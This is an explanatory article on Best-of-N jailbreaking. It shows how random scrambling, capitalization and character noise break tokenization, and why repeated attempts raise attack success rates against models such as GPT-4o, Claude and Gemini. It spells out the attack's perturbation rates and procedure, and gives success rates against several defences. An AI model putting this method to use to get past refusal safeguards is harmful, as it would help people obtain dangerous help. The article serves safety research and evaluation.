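# Misspelling jailbreaks inside the model: tokenization, detokenization and Best-of-N sampling

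## What a language model does with a misspelled request

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which pieces of text are likely to come next and adding one of them. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input "designed to circumvent safety measures" such as this training (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*).

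Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or add a string of characters found by a computer search, while others only misspell it. In the Best-of-N attack, introduced by Hughes and colleagues, the attacker sends many copies of one request, each with different random typos and capitals, until the model answers one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answered one of 159 harmful test requests (0.6%) when asked each once in plain spelling. It answered most of the requests when given enough misspelled copies.

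This is puzzling because a misspelled request is usually still easy to understand. Eye-tracking research summarised in *Word Form Matters* (2025) suggests that fluent readers take in words whole and, with help from the surrounding sentence, recognise them reliably as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Language models have some of the same ability. *Word Form Matters* reports that earlier experiments found GPT-4 could accurately restore heavily scrambled text.

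Language models can handle misspelled text in harmless tasks, but imperfectly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard exam questions with typos, stray spaces and rewordings. In a sample that was checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by about 2%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses. One of its examples asks which option "best expkains" why ice melted faster on a metal surface, which is easy for a person to read. With one word in ten mistyped in this way, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 0.908 to 0.815. Adding filler such as "um" barely affected four smaller models, so longer prompts alone do not explain the losses.

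Neither experiment involved refusals, and lower exam scores do not explain why misspellings can stop a model from refusing. If anything, a model that failed to understand a harmful request should give a useless answer, not a harmful one. Following a misspelled request through the model helps show where refusal might fail even though the model understands the request.

### From characters to the next word

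Before a request reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. A token is often a whole word or part of one. Most tokenizers use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which merges character sequences that often occur together. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can reach a model as a single token or as the pair "ta" and "ble". Typing "tabel" forces this kind of change, because the token for "table" no longer matches the text and the tokenizer must use other tokens.

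Each token number then selects an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that the model learned for that token during training. In Meta's openly available Llama 2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting vector at its token's position, and the rest of the model updates it step by step. Together, the vectors at all the positions form the residual stream.

The updating happens in layers, of which Llama 2 7B has 32. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from other positions, and in these models it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. Both add their output to the residual stream and overwrite nothing, so for every position:

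vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. If a misspelling splits "table" into two pieces, the pieces start at separate positions, and attention has to carry information from one to the other before any single vector can represent the whole word. Researchers call this rebuilding of words in the early layers detokenization.

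The model computes the first token of its reply at the last position of the prompt. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one. Whether a reply opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" therefore depends on the information that has reached the last position of the prompt by the final layer.

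### Refusal as a matter of probability

Most chat systems do not always pick the most probable token. They draw one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two openings were possible and "Sorry" scored 4 points more than "Sure". At temperature 1 the model would open with "Sure" 1.8% of the time. At temperature 2 the figure would be 11.9%, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.03%. Temperature 0 means always taking the top token. In practice even that does not guarantee identical answers: Hughes and colleagues still saw variation at temperature 0, which they put down to rounding differences and to the spreading of computation over many machines.

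Refusal training adjusts the same probabilities. A model trained only to predict large amounts of text does not refuse consistently, so developers train it further on examples of preferred and rejected answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without this second model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Identifying and declining are separate steps, and one may happen without the other.

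Training also doesn't install a rule that blocks an answer. It makes refusal much more likely, but leaves some probability on everything else. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of requests changed at least once among refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Even at temperature 0, the response changed for between 5% and 12% of requests, though some of these changes came from the automated judge rather than the model. Responses varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that responses vary where training left the boundary unclear.

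Models refuse less consistently still at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) first recorded which prompts seven models refused when always choosing the most likely token, then sampled the same prompts ten times at temperature 2, well above Larsen's range. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and not a refusal. Some of those prompts were harmless ones that the models had refused needlessly, so not every such reply is a safety failure. Howard and colleagues also draw on earlier work which found that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. If that is right, whether a model refuses depends heavily on how those few tokens are sampled.

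### Counting successes

Researchers measure jailbreaks on fixed sets of harmful requests, two of which recur throughout this literature. AdvBench has 520 prompts, all written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticise it as repetitive because 24 of the prompts ask for instructions for the same kind of weapon. Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's 510 behaviours by hand after studying AI companies' usage policies, and 400 of them involve only text. The 159 requests in the Best-of-N experiments come from HarmBench's simplest category, in which requests have no accompanying document or image.

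Studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR). For repeated attempts, this is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully at least once in N tries. HarmBench's own procedure has the model respond once to each test prompt at temperature 0, so a HarmBench score and a Best-of-N score measure different things even when the requests are the same.

Papers also differ on what counts as a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues count an attempt, even malicious code that does not run, because they aim to measure the model's safeguards and not its skill. Souly and colleagues measure how much the answer would help an attacker, scoring a refusal as zero and anything else by how specific and convincing it is. Hughes and colleagues count any information relevant to the request, even if it is incomplete.

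An attack that makes thousands of attempts per request produces too many replies for people to read, so researchers use automated judges. The crudest is a keyword search, which records a success whenever the reply lacks phrases such as "I'm sorry". Others are language models, either fine-tuned for the task, like HarmBench's classifier, or prompted with a scoring guide. When Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword search overstated harm by 0.48 on average and HarmBench's classifier by 0.01.

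The ASR can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They measured an ASR of 96.0% when they judged replies by keyword search, and 2.7% when a language model judged them with Souly and colleagues' scoring guide. The final replies of one model, Vicuna, show how this can happen, because 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English and so contained neither a refusal nor any help.

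Judges also miss harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 replies to eight language-model judges, and their estimates of the share of full compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smaller judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when the answers were presented as fiction or history. Human annotators who read a sample found more compliance than Bin Safi's reference judge, an estimated 27.1% against 16.5%.

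A judge's false alarms are especially serious when an attack makes repeated attempts, because one flagged reply is enough to count the request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 attempts at a single request is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this problem in practice. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The paper also checked automated judges against human labels for 6,642 replies to direct requests and several attacks, and found that the judges did little better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. However, another automated judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, so the sample left out the clear refusals, which are easy to judge.

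Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies, then read every reply it flagged as harmful. This makes their figures more trustworthy than a purely automated count, but they would have missed any harmful reply that GPT-4o didn't flag.

### Looking inside, and three questions

Even perfect judging would show only that the model failed to refuse, not whether it had recognised the request as harmful. To find out, researchers examine the numbers inside the model, mostly with two methods.

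A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from a model's internal activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a common form, which multiplies each number in a residual-stream vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Howard and colleagues trained such a probe on the vector at the prompt's last token to estimate whether the model was about to refuse, before it had produced a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it.

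Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causes a model's behavior. A researcher runs the model on one input and stores its activations, runs it on a second input for comparison, and then runs the second input again with one stored activation copied in. For example, the first input might be a harmless sentence about a table, and the second the same sentence with "tabel". If copying a single vector from the correctly spelled run makes the other run behave as though the spelling were correct, that vector carried the information the typo had damaged. Busigin and Pinter score such experiments by how much of the difference between the two runs the copy removes, from 0% for no effect to 100% for full restoration.

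With these tools, the puzzle of the misspelled request divides into three questions:

- What does a perturbation, meaning a random change to the characters, do to the tokens that the model receives?
- Does the model recover the harmful concept from those tokens?
- Why does the success rate grow so regularly with the number of attempts?

How a typo splits a word, whether the model still understands the request, whether it refuses, and how repeated attempts affect success are separate questions. A typo can break a word into unfamiliar pieces that the early layers then put back together, so the number of pieces doesn't show whether the meaning survived. Even if it did, the model might still fail to refuse, because declining is a separate step from recognising harm. Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate without any misspelling. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama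 2 7B in their original wording. When they asked for one reply to each request, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. When they asked for 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, the language model using Souly and colleagues' scoring guide counted half of the requests as answered, and the keyword search counted all of them.

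## The Best-of-N experiments and what they found

Best-of-N combines repeated attempts with random misspelling, so its success rates alone don't measure how much each contributes. Hughes and colleagues, who released the attack in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS in 2025, ran further experiments that help separate the two. They arrived at the method while testing models that accept spoken requests. They found that changing one property of a recording, such as its speed or pitch, raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Combining several random changes and trying many times worked far better, and the same approach worked on text and images.

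### The procedure

A program sends the model one variant of the prompt after another, passes each reply to an automated judge, and stops at the first reply judged harmful or after N attempts. It doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later alterations. It also doesn't need access to the model's internal activations or token probabilities.

For text, Hughes and colleagues applied three perturbations together. In words longer than three characters, the program scrambles the middle characters with probability 0.6 and leaves the first and last in place. It capitalizes characters at random, also with probability 0.6. With probability 0.06 per character, it replaces a character with its neighbour in ASCII, the standard numbering of keyboard characters, so that "h" becomes "g" or "i". Scrambling might turn "weather" into "whtaeer", capitalization might turn that into "WhTAeEr", and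 replacing the "h" might produce "WiTAeEr".

They chose these rates by checking that people could still read the requests after all three changes. Character noise has the lowest rate because it hurts readability most. On average, it changes about five characters in an 80-character request. With so many random choices in each copy, the model almost never receives the same text twice.

GPT-4o judged the replies using HarmBench's grading instructions. It sometimes flagged harmless replies, so Hughes and colleagues added rules to screen out common mistakes. To count as harmful, a reply had to be longer than 50 words and differ from the request by more than eight words. It also couldn't contain certain phrases that models tend to use when trying to decode garbled text instead of answering it.

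When a human reviewer overturned a flag, the request counted as a failure, even though the program had stopped at that flag without using its remaining attempts. The final success rates may therefore be too low. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large N. They also switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini service, so the Gemini results describe the model without it.

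### Success rates on text

The main experiment tried up to 10,000 variants of each of the 159 HarmBench requests at temperature 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the requests when asked each once in plain spelling, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them. The table gives the attack success rates for six models from 2024.

| Model | 100 variants | 1,000 variants | 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
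| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Hughes and colleagues estimated the figures for smaller numbers of variants by drawing attempts at random from the recorded runs, not by running separate experiments. These estimates tend to be too high because each run stopped at its first success. If a model first answered a request on attempt 500, a random draw of 100 attempts from that run includes the success a fifth of the time, even though the first 499 attempts failed. The last column doesn't have this problem because it uses the complete runs.

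Even so, many requests succeeded early. An estimated 53% to 71% of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 variants, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. After that, each further gain took many more attempts, and the pattern was regular enough for Hughes and colleagues to fit a power law.

The attack also worked against models with additional defences. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. A small Llama 3 model trained this way answered 52% of requests, against 94% for the ordinary version. Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, answered 5% in the standard attack, but changing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) raised this to 67%. In the NeurIPS version, Hughes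 and colleagues add that the attack gets past reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before replying.

### Success rates on images and speech

Best-of-N also works without misspelling. In the image experiments, Hughes and colleagues put each request, spelled normally, inside a picture. They varied the font, size, colour and position of the text, the size of the picture, and the coloured blocks behind the text. With up to 7,200 pictures per request, the success rate ranged from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Pictures generally worked less well than misspelled text on the same model. GPT-4o, for example, answered 56% of the requests as pictures and 87% as text after the same number of attempts.

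For the speech experiments, people read the requests aloud. The program then varied the speed, pitch and volume of the recordings and mixed in background speech, noise and music. With up to 7,200 versions per request, the success rate was 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and the voice version of GPT-4o, and 87% for DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to altered speech than to misspelled text.

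### Repeating the request without misspelling it

To test whether the misspellings matter, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those for 500 misspelled variants. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the variants succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which implies a rate of about 7% for the plain requests.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports a 22-fold gain over plain repetition for GPT-4o and a 3.5-fold gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it seems to have swapped the two models. The success rates given with those gains, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, roughly match the other model's rate in the full results, where Claude reached 57% after 500 variants and GPT-4o reached 66%. If the names are swapped, plain repetition succeeded on about 2.5% of requests for Claude and 19% for GPT-4o. If only the success rates are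 swapped, the figures are about 16% for Claude and 3% for GPT-4o. Either way, misspelled variants did far better than plain repetition.

Resampling the same prompt therefore accounts for only a minority of the successes on these models, but this may not hold for others. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 7B to half of their requests just by repeating them, and they describe its safety training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion." Their model, requests and judge differed from those in the Best-of-N experiments, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

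Misspelling must raise the average success rate of a single attempt, at least for many requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it helps by making the model's replies more varied, but variety alone can't produce the gain over repeating the plain request. Biroli (2026) explains in *Escaping Alignment* that when every attempt uses a new variant, a request's chance of being answered depends only on the average success rate of its variants. If that average were no higher than the plain request's success rate, Best-of-N would do no better than repetition.

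They could do this without making most variants any more effective. Suppose a plain request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and 99 in 100 variants have the same chance, but the other one succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate across variants is then about 1 in 900. Over 500 attempts, repeating the plain request has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while trying a new variant each time has a 42% chance.

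A further speech experiment is consistent with this. When Hughes and colleagues applied the same alteration on every attempt, the success rate still rose with repeated requests, but much more slowly than with fresh alterations. If an alteration doesn't suit a particular request, repeating it won't change that, but trying new ones may eventually turn up a suitable one.

### Lowering the temperature

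Random token sampling also makes the model's responses vary, so Hughes and colleagues reran Best-of-N at temperature 0 to see how much the attack depends on it. On text, the success rate fell by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). They describe the drop as surprisingly small.

Unlike perturbing the requests, sending them unchanged 500 times at temperature 0 brought almost no additional successes, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So the attack does not need randomly sampled replies, because changing the spelling can be enough to change the top-scoring reply from a refusal to an answer. Replies still vary slightly at temperature 0, but Hughes and colleagues think this contributes little compared with the perturbations.

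Temperature mattered more for speech. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the audio models filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the variation the attacker adds and make the attack depend more on random sampling.

### Sending a successful variant again

If a particular misspelling reliably disabled refusal, a variant that worked once should keep working. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful variant again 100 times, unchanged, and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

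| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These rows average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. Elsewhere, the paper gives inconsistent averages for temperature 1, including 30% and 32%, and an average of 47% for temperature 0.

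Successful variants usually failed when sent again at temperature 1, while at temperature 0 most worked either nearly every time or almost never. We would expect this if some variants made a harmful answer the model's most likely response and others only made it likely enough to appear once by chance. Judging by these averages, the second kind was more common.

But chance can't be the whole explanation either. If every variant of a request were equally likely to succeed, resending a successful one would work no better than sending a new one. For a request that took thousands of attempts to break, the resent variant would then succeed well under 1% of the time. The rates in the table are far higher, although they are averages that include easy requests, on which many variants work. Most likely, variants of the same request differ widely in how often they work, and the ones that succeeded the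 first time are mostly the more effective ones.

Biroli tested this more directly on small open models by collecting 300 replies to each of 100 altered versions of a request. Most of these experiments added random noise to the token embeddings instead of misspelling the text. Biroli trained a probe on the vector at the last token of the altered prompt. On held-out data, the probe accounted for 69% of the variation in success between versions of the same request. So some altered prompts leave the model more likely to comply than others, and the difference is already present inside the model before it starts to reply.

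In the speech experiments, an alteration that had worked once usually failed when tried again, and small changes to the recording made it less reliable still. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, resending the same successful recordings produced a harmful answer about 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%, so a few recordings accounted for much of the average. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" before applying the same alteration cut the average to about 2.5%. Regenerating a recording with the same settings cut it to about 10%. A person could not hear the difference in the new file, but more than half of the numbers encoding its sound wave had changed slightly.

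### Looking for patterns in what works

Hughes and colleagues also looked for features that successful variants might share. For text, they gave language models lists of variants that had worked and variants that had failed, and asked the models to describe each group. The descriptions did not differ significantly. This is a weak test, since a language model could easily miss a statistical pattern in thousands of random letters, or one that depends on how the tokenizer divides them.

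The researchers examined speech more thoroughly. They applied the same 480 random alterations to every spoken request and tested the results on two Gemini models. No single alteration worked on more than 4% of the requests. They also trained standard statistical classifiers to predict success from the alteration's settings and a numerical summary of the original recording. The best classifier using both scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The topic of a request didn't indicate which alterations would work on it.

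These results are evidence against a universal alteration, at least for speech. They don't show that success is random, because the effect of an alteration could depend on the exact request in a way these classifiers couldn't detect. Biroli's probe did much better at a related task, predicting how versions of a request would differ in success. It used the model's activations after the model had processed the prompt, whereas the speech classifiers had only descriptions of the input.

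### Requests that are hard for every model

The difficulty of a request is fairly stable across models, even though individual variants may be unreliable. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many variants it took to get a harmful answer, with requests that never got one tied in last place. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8.

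Those figures are high given how much chance affects each run. Even runs on GPT-4o mini alone, with different random perturbations, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. Which requests were hard was therefore almost as consistent between two different models as between runs on one model. The model with circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against a somewhat different set of requests.

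The number of attempts needed was much less consistent than the ranking. For a single request, it often varied by several orders of magnitude across runs and models. Luck alone produces a wide spread. If each variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, one run in ten will succeed within about 105 attempts, and another one in ten will need more than 2,300.

A complete explanation of Best-of-N therefore has to account for the request as well as the random spelling. Developers may have trained different models to refuse the same kinds of request most firmly, or some requests may be easier to answer in a way that counts as harmful. Some of the agreement between models may also come from the grading, because GPT-4o judged the replies from every model and any relevant information counted as a success.

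### Measurements on later models

Researchers have since repeated the attack on newer models, though these are mostly small and much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran the text attack on the same 159 requests with 1,000 variants each. GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered 92.6% of the requests according to HarmBench's classifier and 88.6% according to a second automated judge. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 97.6% and 88.0%.

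In the original experiments, attacks on the older GPT-4o mini had reached an 85% success rate after 1,000 variants. This gives no sign that the newer GPT-4.1 mini was more resistant, but the results can't be compared closely because its figures come from automated judges, without the human review used for the original figures.

Feng and colleagues also found that a model's response to one attempt can be a poor predictor of its response to many. On GPT-4.1 mini, misspelling initially worked less well than an attack in which a specially trained model writes text to add to the request. By the fifteenth attempt, misspelling was working better. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack, according to HarmBench's classifier.

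Biroli tested up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests on two small Qwen models. The overall success rates are weak evidence of how secure the models are, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise until roughly 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded. The results are more useful for showing how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. Granite Guardian, an automated judge, flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same replies. When people reviewed a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's.

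Biroli therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with HarmBench's labels and once counting only replies that both judges had flagged. Under these stricter standards, up to 43 of the 400 requests never received a harmful answer. The rest did at least once, but some of these successes may be false alarms, because reviewers had rejected about one in five of HarmBench's flags and about one in eight of the flags on which both judges agreed.

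## How typos, capitals and character noise change the tokens

Changing a few characters in a request can change many of its tokens, because the tokenizer's rules come from ordinary, mostly correct writing.

### How byte-pair encoding works

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method, so that translation systems could handle words missing from their training data. Earlier systems had a fixed list of words and looked up the rest in a dictionary. With BPE, a system can build an unfamiliar word from smaller pieces.

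A program builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and counting how often each adjacent pair occurs within the words of a large text collection. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, records the join as a merge rule, and counts again with the new token in place. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the collection contains only "garden" five times, "pen" three times, "garlic" twice, and "den" and "gas" once each. The letters "e" and "n" appear side by side nine times, more than any other pair, so the first rule is e+n. The next rules are g+a (eight times), ga+r (seven), d+en (six) and gar+den (five). After these five merges, "garden" is a single token, while "garlic" is still split into four tokens, gar/l/i/c.

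The program does the counting only once. When new text arrives, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merge rules in the order the program learned them, as *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023) describes. The table shows how the five rules apply to "garden" and three misspellings.

| Rule | garden | gaRden | gadren | gareen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g/a/r/d/e/n | g/a/R/d/e/n | g/a/d/r/e/n | g/a/r/e/e/n |
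| e+n | g/a/r/d/en | g/a/R/d/en | g/a/d/r/en | g/a/r/e/en |
| g+a | ga/r/d/en | ga/R/d/en | ga/d/r/en | ga/r/e/en |
| ga+r | gar/d/en | ga/R/d/en | ga/d/r/en | gar/e/en |
| d+en | gar/den | ga/R/den | ga/d/r/en | gar/e/en |
| gar+den | garden | ga/R/den | ga/d/r/en | gar/e/en |

All four strings have six letters, but the correct spelling becomes one token and the misspellings become three or four.

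A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows more than one way to split a word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls the split that the tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into p/enguin, for example, although peng/uin would spell the same word. Neither split follows the word's meaning, because BPE is based only on frequency. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), Mistral 7B's tokenizer splits "genders" into g/enders, so neither token contains the word "gender".

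Unlike the tokenizer in the example, real tokenizers have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and many start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. Many also treat a word with a space before it as different from the same word without one. The same misspelling can therefore produce different pieces in different models.

### Why one typo can move several boundaries

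A merge can happen only if both of its parts are present and next to each other. In "gareen", the missing "d" prevents d+en, and without "den" the last merge can't happen either. In "gadren", swapping two letters separates "ga" from "r" and "d" from "en", which blocks three of the five merges.

Real tokenizers behave the same way. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists how several of them split "doctor", normally a single token, after a typo swaps its last two letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into doct/ro, and Llama 3.2's splits it into do/ct/ro. Llama's boundary between "do" and "ct" falls in a part of the word that the typo didn't change.

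A typo can also split a word into misleading pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token that becomes you/neg when misspelled as "youneg". The first piece is a common word with an unrelated meaning, so the model has to use the second piece to detect that "you" is not the intended word.

Typos disrupt common words the most. The letter pairs in a common word occur so often that BPE usually merges the whole word into one token, and the model learns that token's embedding from a very large number of examples. Almost any edit to the word removes that token. A rare word is already split into several pieces, so an edit to one piece may leave the others intact. Altıntaş and colleagues observed a similar pattern across tokenizers, with those that keep more words whole tending to be more vulnerable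 to typos than those that routinely use smaller pieces.

Very common typos may be an exception. If "teh" occurs often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary, it can get its own token, and the model can then learn its meaning as it would for any other word. Random perturbations rarely produce such common typos.

### Capitals, scrambling and character noise

Best-of-N combines three perturbations that change the tokens in different ways. Capitalization keeps every letter in place, so people can read "gaRden" almost as easily as "garden". But most tokenizers treat "r" and "R" as unrelated characters, so a merge rule for one doesn't apply to the other.

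Vocabularies include some capitalized words because ordinary writing does. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) show in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that Llama 3 has single tokens for "running" and "Running", but splits "RUNNING" into RUN/NING and "RuNnInG" into Ru/N/n/In/G. Gemma 2 has a single token even for "RUNNING", but splits "RuNnInG" into the same five pieces.

Random capitalization seldom produces a common pattern. A six-letter word can be capitalized in 64 ways, but ordinary text rarely uses any except all lower case, all capitals and a capital first letter. If each letter becomes a capital with probability 0.6, the chance of getting one of those three is about 5.7%.

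*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows how capitalization can change a sentence's tokens. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits "This is a string, or is it?" into nine tokens. Randomly changing the capitalization raised the count to 13, and the two versions shared only four tokens: "a", "or", the comma and the question mark.

Scrambling also keeps every letter but changes the order, which matters because BPE depends on which letters are next to each other. It can disrupt longer words more because it can rearrange all the letters between the first and last.

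Character noise replaces letters, which removes some of the original information and can even produce another word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models no longer answered correctly. Both words have their own tokens, so the meaning can change while the number of tokens stays the same.

Because Best-of-N applies the three perturbations together, very few longer words escape. A six-letter word in lower case has a 0.4 chance of not being scrambled, a 0.4 chance per letter of staying in lower case, and a 0.94 chance per letter of avoiding character noise:

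0.4 × 0.4⁶ × 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.001

Only about one six-letter word in 900 comes through unchanged. The true figure is slightly higher, because a shuffle sometimes puts the letters back in their original order. Capitals cause most of the loss. Without them, about 28% of six-letter words would survive. Three-letter words, which the program never scrambles, survive about 5% of the time. Short words such as "a" and "to" are therefore the most likely to reach the model intact, but they reveal little about the request's topic.

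Combining perturbations can also split a word into more tokens. With the five merge rules above, "gadren" still contains the pieces "ga" and "en". If three letters are also capitalized, as in "gAdREn", no rule applies and the tokenizer returns six single characters.

### Measuring the change in the tokens

The simplest way to measure the change is to count the tokens. Zhu and colleagues mistyped one letter in a tenth of the words in a set of school mathematics problems, and the average length rose only from 59 to 62 tokens, though one problem went from 48 to 63. Dillitzer and colleagues tested capitals on Qwen2.5 7B with texts that averaged 202 tokens. Writing everything in capitals added 7.7% to the token count. Alternating capitals and lower case, with only the answer in all capitals, added 22.7%.

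The number of tokens alone understates the change, because a misspelled word can have different tokens without having more of them. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) instead used token-edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Going from the single token "garden" to ga/R/den takes one replacement and two insertions, so the distance is three.

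Across five tokenizers, Tao and colleagues found that changing a single character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. With the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama tokenizers, randomly replacing a tenth of all characters changed the token sequence by 66 to 71 edits per 100 original tokens, compared with about 11 for deleting a tenth of the words.

That sixfold gap exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of noise. Replacing a tenth of the characters alters about 41% of five-letter words, so it affects far more words than deleting one word in ten. Comparing single edits is fairer, and the gap there is roughly two- or threefold.

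Scattered changes also alter the tokens more than concentrated ones. When Tao and colleagues altered the same share of characters in unbroken runs of 12 instead of scattering the changes, the token-edit distance fell by half, from 0.73 to 0.36 per token. Best-of-N scatters its capitals and character replacements throughout the request.

A large token-edit distance doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of meaning. When Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token-edit distance, deleting words moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far as altering characters did. This is probably because a misspelled word leaves clues from which the model can recover it.

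### Effects on ordinary tasks

The changed tokens affect what models predict. Tao and colleagues gave 18 open models the same sentences with and without character noise and compared the next-token probabilities using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the divergence ranged from 0.24 for Llama 2 7B to 0.36 for Qwen2.5 32B. The three largest models, with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, had the three highest values, so greater size did not make models more robust by this measure.

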